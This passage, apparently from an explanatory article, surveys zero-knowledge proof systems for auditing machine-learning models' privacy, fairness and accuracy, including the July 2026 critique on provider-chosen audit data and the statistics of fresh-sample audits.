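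Shamsabadi and colleagues recognise this problem, which they call sharing information across data points, and suggest extending the system to prove that it did not happen. They also argue that the joint seed gives a lender less reason to manipulate its data. This is true of a lender trying to tailor its records to noise it can predict, but it does not help with the street column. A fuller proof could start from the raw records and include the data preparation in the circuit, though it would still depend on the raw records being real. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, say that existing work on proofs of training generally assumes that they are. Gefei Tan also co-authored Confidential-DPproof.

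### Larger models

Researchers had already proved non-private training for much larger models. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proved a training step for an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters in under a second, using a graphics processor and batches of 64. Private training is harder to prove because the system has to compute and clip each example's gradient separately, rather than treat the batch as a single calculation.

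A real training run also has many steps. Kaizen, a 2024 system by Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues for proving non-private training, takes 882 seconds to prove each step for VGG-11, a moderately sized image network. Tan and colleagues calculated from such figures that proving a full run of 150 passes over 50,000 images would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years. They estimated 26,016 hours even for LeNet, which is tiny by current standards.

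VeriDP is the closest successor to Confidential-DPproof. Abdolmaleki and colleagues used it to prove private training steps for ResNet-18, an image network with 11.2 million parameters, on a single processor core. Twenty batches took 86 minutes. Two smaller networks, with about 102,000 and 422,000 parameters, took 53 and 218 seconds. At the reported rate of 8.3 to 8.5 seconds per example, proving one pass over the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take about 115 hours for ResNet-18. The model has over 250 times as many parameters as the logistic regression, but each example takes only about six times as long.

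Anyone can check a VeriDP proof in 2 to 5 milliseconds, whereas Confidential-DPproof convinces only the auditor who took part. To allow this, VeriDP removes the auditor's random string. The lender derives the seed from its own k and a hash, a scrambled fingerprint, of the commitment to k. It could therefore try many values of k in private, train with each, and publish a proof only for the run it likes best. Abdolmaleki and colleagues argue that their design prevents this, but they also recommend safeguards such as logging the commitment publicly before training and mixing in random numbers from a public source. Mixing in public random numbers largely restores the protection the auditor's string provided, as long as the lender cannot try again with a new k after seeing those numbers.

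So far, the proofs for language models cover non-private training. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, reported 17 to 31 seconds per step for LoRA, which reduces the computation needed to adapt a model by training only small add-on matrices. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a faster approach, for models about a hundred times larger than any in the earlier systems it lists. It certifies the outcome of training by running the finished model forward once, so the computation required does not grow with the number of training steps. It cannot show that the training was private, because it skips those steps, where clipping and noise are applied.

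## 2025 and 2026: from certified training data to fresh audit data

A Confidential-PROFITT certificate covers the records a lender trained on, which may differ from later applications. OATH, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, proves fairness on the applications the lender receives. The conference paper, *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*, uses "online" to mean data that arrives while the model is in use. Shamsabadi and Hamed Haddadi co-authored it after working on Confidential-DPproof.

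### Checking the decisions people received

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Online Fairness* (Rathi, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2026) divides OATH into a service phase and an audit phase. In the service phase, an applicant sends the lender a signed application, the lender returns a signed decision, and the applicant sends the auditor a commitment to both. If the records later disagree, the signatures show who is at fault. An earlier version of the paper, *OATH* (Franzese, Shahin Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024), reported that this exchange took about 0.23 seconds. It is quick because nobody has to produce a zero-knowledge proof while the applicant waits.

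In the audit phase, the lender commits to all the applications and decisions, and proves that the approval rates of the two groups differ by less than an agreed limit. This proof only involves counting, so it takes little computation. But the lender may have altered some records before committing to them, or made some decisions with a different model. The two sides therefore pick ν applications at random from each group. For each one, the lender proves that the committed model gives the recorded decision and that the record matches the applicant's commitment.

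Altering one man's record changes the approval rate for men by at most one divided by the number of men. To shift the measured gap by ε, the lender has to alter at least a share ε/2 of the records in one of the groups. The chance that the random checks miss every altered record is then at most

(1 − ε/2)<sup>ν</sup>.

With 3,800 checks per group, a lender that reports a gap of 0.16 as 0.15 has about a five-in-a-billion chance of escaping detection. If it understates the gap by only 0.0025, the chance rises to 0.9 percent. These chances do not depend on the total number of applications, so 7,600 checks across the two groups are enough for a hundred thousand applications or ten million. Sampling each group separately matters when one group is small. If 2 percent of applicants were women, a sample of 7,600 from all applicants would include only about 150 women.

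Franzese and colleagues needed about 83 minutes on a laptop to audit a logistic regression with 7,600 checks. For ResNet-101, an image network with 42.5 million parameters, they estimated 9.7 seconds per query, or 112 days for a million queries. Proving each decision separately, at 535 seconds each, would take 17 years. A preliminary fairness check with 10,358 records would take more than half of the 112 days. This check is not one of the two phases in the later version.

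OATH assumes that the lender, the applicants and the auditor do not collude, and that the lender cannot invent applicants. Franzese and colleagues argue that severe legal penalties prevent companies and regulators from colluding, but this argument is less convincing for applicants. A lender with enough cooperative or fictitious applicants could even out its approval rates, and the proof would still verify. Identity checks make this difficult for a bank, but an online service that accepts anyone with an email address would be more vulnerable. The auditor also discovers that a model is unfair only after the model has made decisions about real people.

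### Individuals and larger networks

A lender can approve the same share of each group and still treat individuals unfairly. Rathi and colleagues give the example of picking the most creditworthy members of one group and the least creditworthy of the other. They extended OATH to check that applicants with similar finances get the same decision whatever their group. This means comparing every pair of applicants, or about 500 billion pairs for a million applicants.

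*FairProof* (2024) avoids these comparisons by giving each applicant a personal certificate of how fairly the model treats people similar to them. It uses no reference dataset that the lender could tailor. However, each applicant waits almost four minutes for a proof about a network with only 130 parameters, and nobody gets any assurance before the model goes into use.

FairZK, a 2025 system by Tianyu Zhang and colleagues, handles much larger networks. It proved the fairness of a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. It is fast because it calculates an upper limit on unfairness from the model's parameters and summary information about the inputs, without running the model on individual records. The auditor has to trust that summary information, and the limit can be higher than the unfairness measured on actual records.

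### The July 2026 critique

In July 2026, Luck, Papernot and four co-authors re-examined the field, including Papernot's own earlier work. They showed that a provider that controls its training data can hold a valid certificate for a model that lacks the certified property on new data. They found six of nine published systems at least partly vulnerable, including Confidential-PROFITT and Confidential-DPproof. Three of the six count as vulnerable because their papers suggest auditing with public datasets, which a provider can study in advance. OATH and FairProof are among the three systems without this weakness, although OATH's preliminary check is vulnerable if the lender chooses the records for it.

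The proofs establish what they were designed to, but only about a dataset that the provider chose or had already seen. Luck and colleagues do not call the cryptography broken, and Confidential-PROFITT's guarantee still holds if the lender commits to its training data honestly, as the paper assumed.

### Commit, sample, prove

For accuracy, the difference between a dataset and a population comes down to two numbers:

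measured error = wrong answers on the audit dataset / n

true error = Pr[the model is wrong about a new case from the population]

where n is the size of the audit dataset. An auditor wants to know the true error but can only check the measured error. One is a good estimate of the other if the auditor draws the dataset at random and the model does not depend on it. Luck and colleagues' remedy secures this independence through the order of the steps.

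1. The lender commits to its finished model.
2. The auditor draws n cases at random from the population and sends them to the lender.
3. The lender proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes the agreed test on those cases.

The lender sees the audit dataset in step 2, when it can no longer change the model. Daniel Kang and colleagues had already used this order in 2022, in a system where a provider forfeits a deposit if it fails to prove the promised accuracy. Luck and colleagues added a security definition that covers the whole population and proved that the protocol meets it. Existing proofs of accuracy can serve as step 3, so developers do not have to build that step from scratch.

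The protocol tests the finished model without using the training data. Auditors also tested finished models before 2023, but here the model stays secret and the lender has to fix it in advance. The old difficulty with test samples also returns, because the auditor must decide which population to draw them from.

### How much data an audit needs

Suppose the auditor wants the true error to be at most 5 percent. Even an honest random sample can be unlucky, so the auditor allows a margin δ and accepts a measured error of up to 5 percent plus δ. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about random samples, limits the chance of a misleading one:

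Pr[measured and true error differ by at least δ] ≤ 2e<sup>−2nδ²</sup>.

With 10,000 cases and a margin of 0.02, the right-hand side is 2e<sup>−8</sup>, or about 0.0007. A model with a true error of 5 percent or less therefore has at most a 0.0007 probability of failing. The same limit applies to the probability that a model with a true error above 9 percent passes, since its measured error would have to be at least two points too low.

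| Cases | Margin | Auditor accepts measured error up to | True error is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 7% | 9% |
| 40,000 | 0.01 | 6% | 7% |

Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The figures in the last column are conservative because Hoeffding's inequality holds for every possible error rate. With 10,000 cases and a true error of 8 percent, the measured error has a standard deviation of 0.27 points, so the model would pass about once in 10,000 audits.

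These probabilities are for a single attempt. If a lender submitted 1,000 different bad models, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 49 percent, even with fresh data each time. An auditor should therefore limit the number of attempts, or at least count them.

Demographic parity needs more data, because each group's approval rate has its own sampling error. The auditor accepts a measured gap of up to the limit plus 2δ, and can then conclude that the true gap is at most the limit plus 4δ. The chance of a wrong verdict is at most 4e<sup>−2mδ²</sup>, where m is the number of people in the smaller group. With a limit of 0.10 and a δ of 0.02, the true gap could be as high as 0.18, almost twice the limit. Lowering this bound to 0.12, with a 0.001 chance of error, would take about 166,000 people from each group by this formula. A sharper statistical test might need around 50,000.

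*AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairness audit that also takes place entirely before deployment. Three of the five researchers also worked on the July critique. Their system, presented at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) in August 2026, combines commitments and zero-knowledge proofs with coin tossing. It generates the test data openly so a dishonest party cannot manipulate it. This protects the lender too, since an auditor who picks the test cases alone could choose ones that make a fair model look bad.

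Masserova and colleagues tested the system on decision trees, neural networks and XGBoost. For an XGBoost model with 100 trees of depth 3, and 10,000 test cases with 10 features each, generating the proof took 42 seconds and checking it took 2 seconds. At that speed, computation is unlikely to be the main obstacle to such an audit, and finding suitable test cases may well be harder.

### Why private training needs something else

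Fresh audit data cannot replace the proof in Confidential-DPproof. An auditor can measure a model's accuracy or approval rates by running it on new cases, but differential privacy depends on how the lender trained the model. The proof therefore has to use records that the lender supplied.

Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their record with their own digital key. The lender would prove, without revealing the records, that each has a valid signature from a different person. An auditor could then rule out invented records and multiple records from one person, which matters because the guarantee protects each record separately.

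The auditor would still need evidence that the keys belong to real people, since a lender could otherwise create keys and sign records itself. A government identity scheme might provide that evidence. The signature also doesn't cover columns that the lender later adds to the record. A bank using ten years of old loans would have to ask its former borrowers for signatures. Luck and colleagues leave to future work an efficient version and a proof that it withstands other kinds of forged data.

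### Adapting Confidential-PROFITT

Confidential-PROFITT looks easier to repair. The lender could commit to its tree, receive fresh records from the auditor, and run the existing proof on them instead of on the training records. But the proof checks the tree's intermediate nodes as well as its final decisions, and Luck and colleagues note that their analysis of demographic parity does not automatically extend to intermediate nodes.

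Few records reach the lower nodes. In a full tree with eight levels of questions, the last level has 128 nodes, so an audit dataset of 10,000 records leaves an average of 78 for each. Even if men and women in the population answered every question identically, chance differences in a sample of 78 would push the measured information about sex above a limit of 0.05 bits at about one node in fifty. Two or three of the 128 nodes would therefore probably fail, even though the tree is perfectly fair.

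The auditor could raise the limit for nodes that few records reach, or demand a much larger dataset. It would be simpler to drop the checks on intermediate nodes and prove only the overall approval rates. Luck and colleagues have already worked out the statistics for those rates. An auditor would then no longer catch a tree that favours men in one part and women in another, unless it tested those groups of applicants separately.

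### From one audit to regular use

An audit dataset can be used for only one audit, because the lender sees it during the proof. Luck and colleagues think an audit is unlikely to be secure if it relies on a public dataset or reuses one that the lender has largely seen. At 10,000 cases per audit, a lender that retrains its model every month and wants a new certificate each time would need 120,000 fresh cases a year.

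Fresh cases are easier to find for some tests than for others. Testing demographic parity requires only applications and the sensitive attribute. Testing accuracy also requires the correct answers, and a lender may wait years to find out whether a loan was repaid. By then, those applicants may no longer resemble current ones. The audit also discloses the cases to the lender, so the people in them must have agreed to this, or the auditor must remove anything that could identify them.

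Luck and colleagues mention two alternatives to collecting new data for every audit. The first is secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties compute a result from inputs they keep hidden from each other. The auditor could then reuse the dataset, but the computation would be heavier. The second is to continuously audit the applications that arrive while the model is in use, as OATH does. This provides no assurance before deployment, but it automatically tests the model on its actual applicants.

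Customers also need to know that the lender still uses the certified model. Based on timings Franzese and colleagues cite, proving each decision against the published commitment would take 5.9 seconds for a small image network with 62,000 parameters and 535 seconds for ResNet-101.

Spot checks like those in OATH would take far less computation. If a lender used another model for 1 percent of its decisions, 500 random checks would have about a 0.7 percent chance of missing this. For ResNet-101, the proofs for those checks would take about three days, however many decisions the lender had made. Customers would still have to send the auditor commitments to their applications and decisions, as in OATH. Otherwise, the lender could leave the other model's decisions out of its records.
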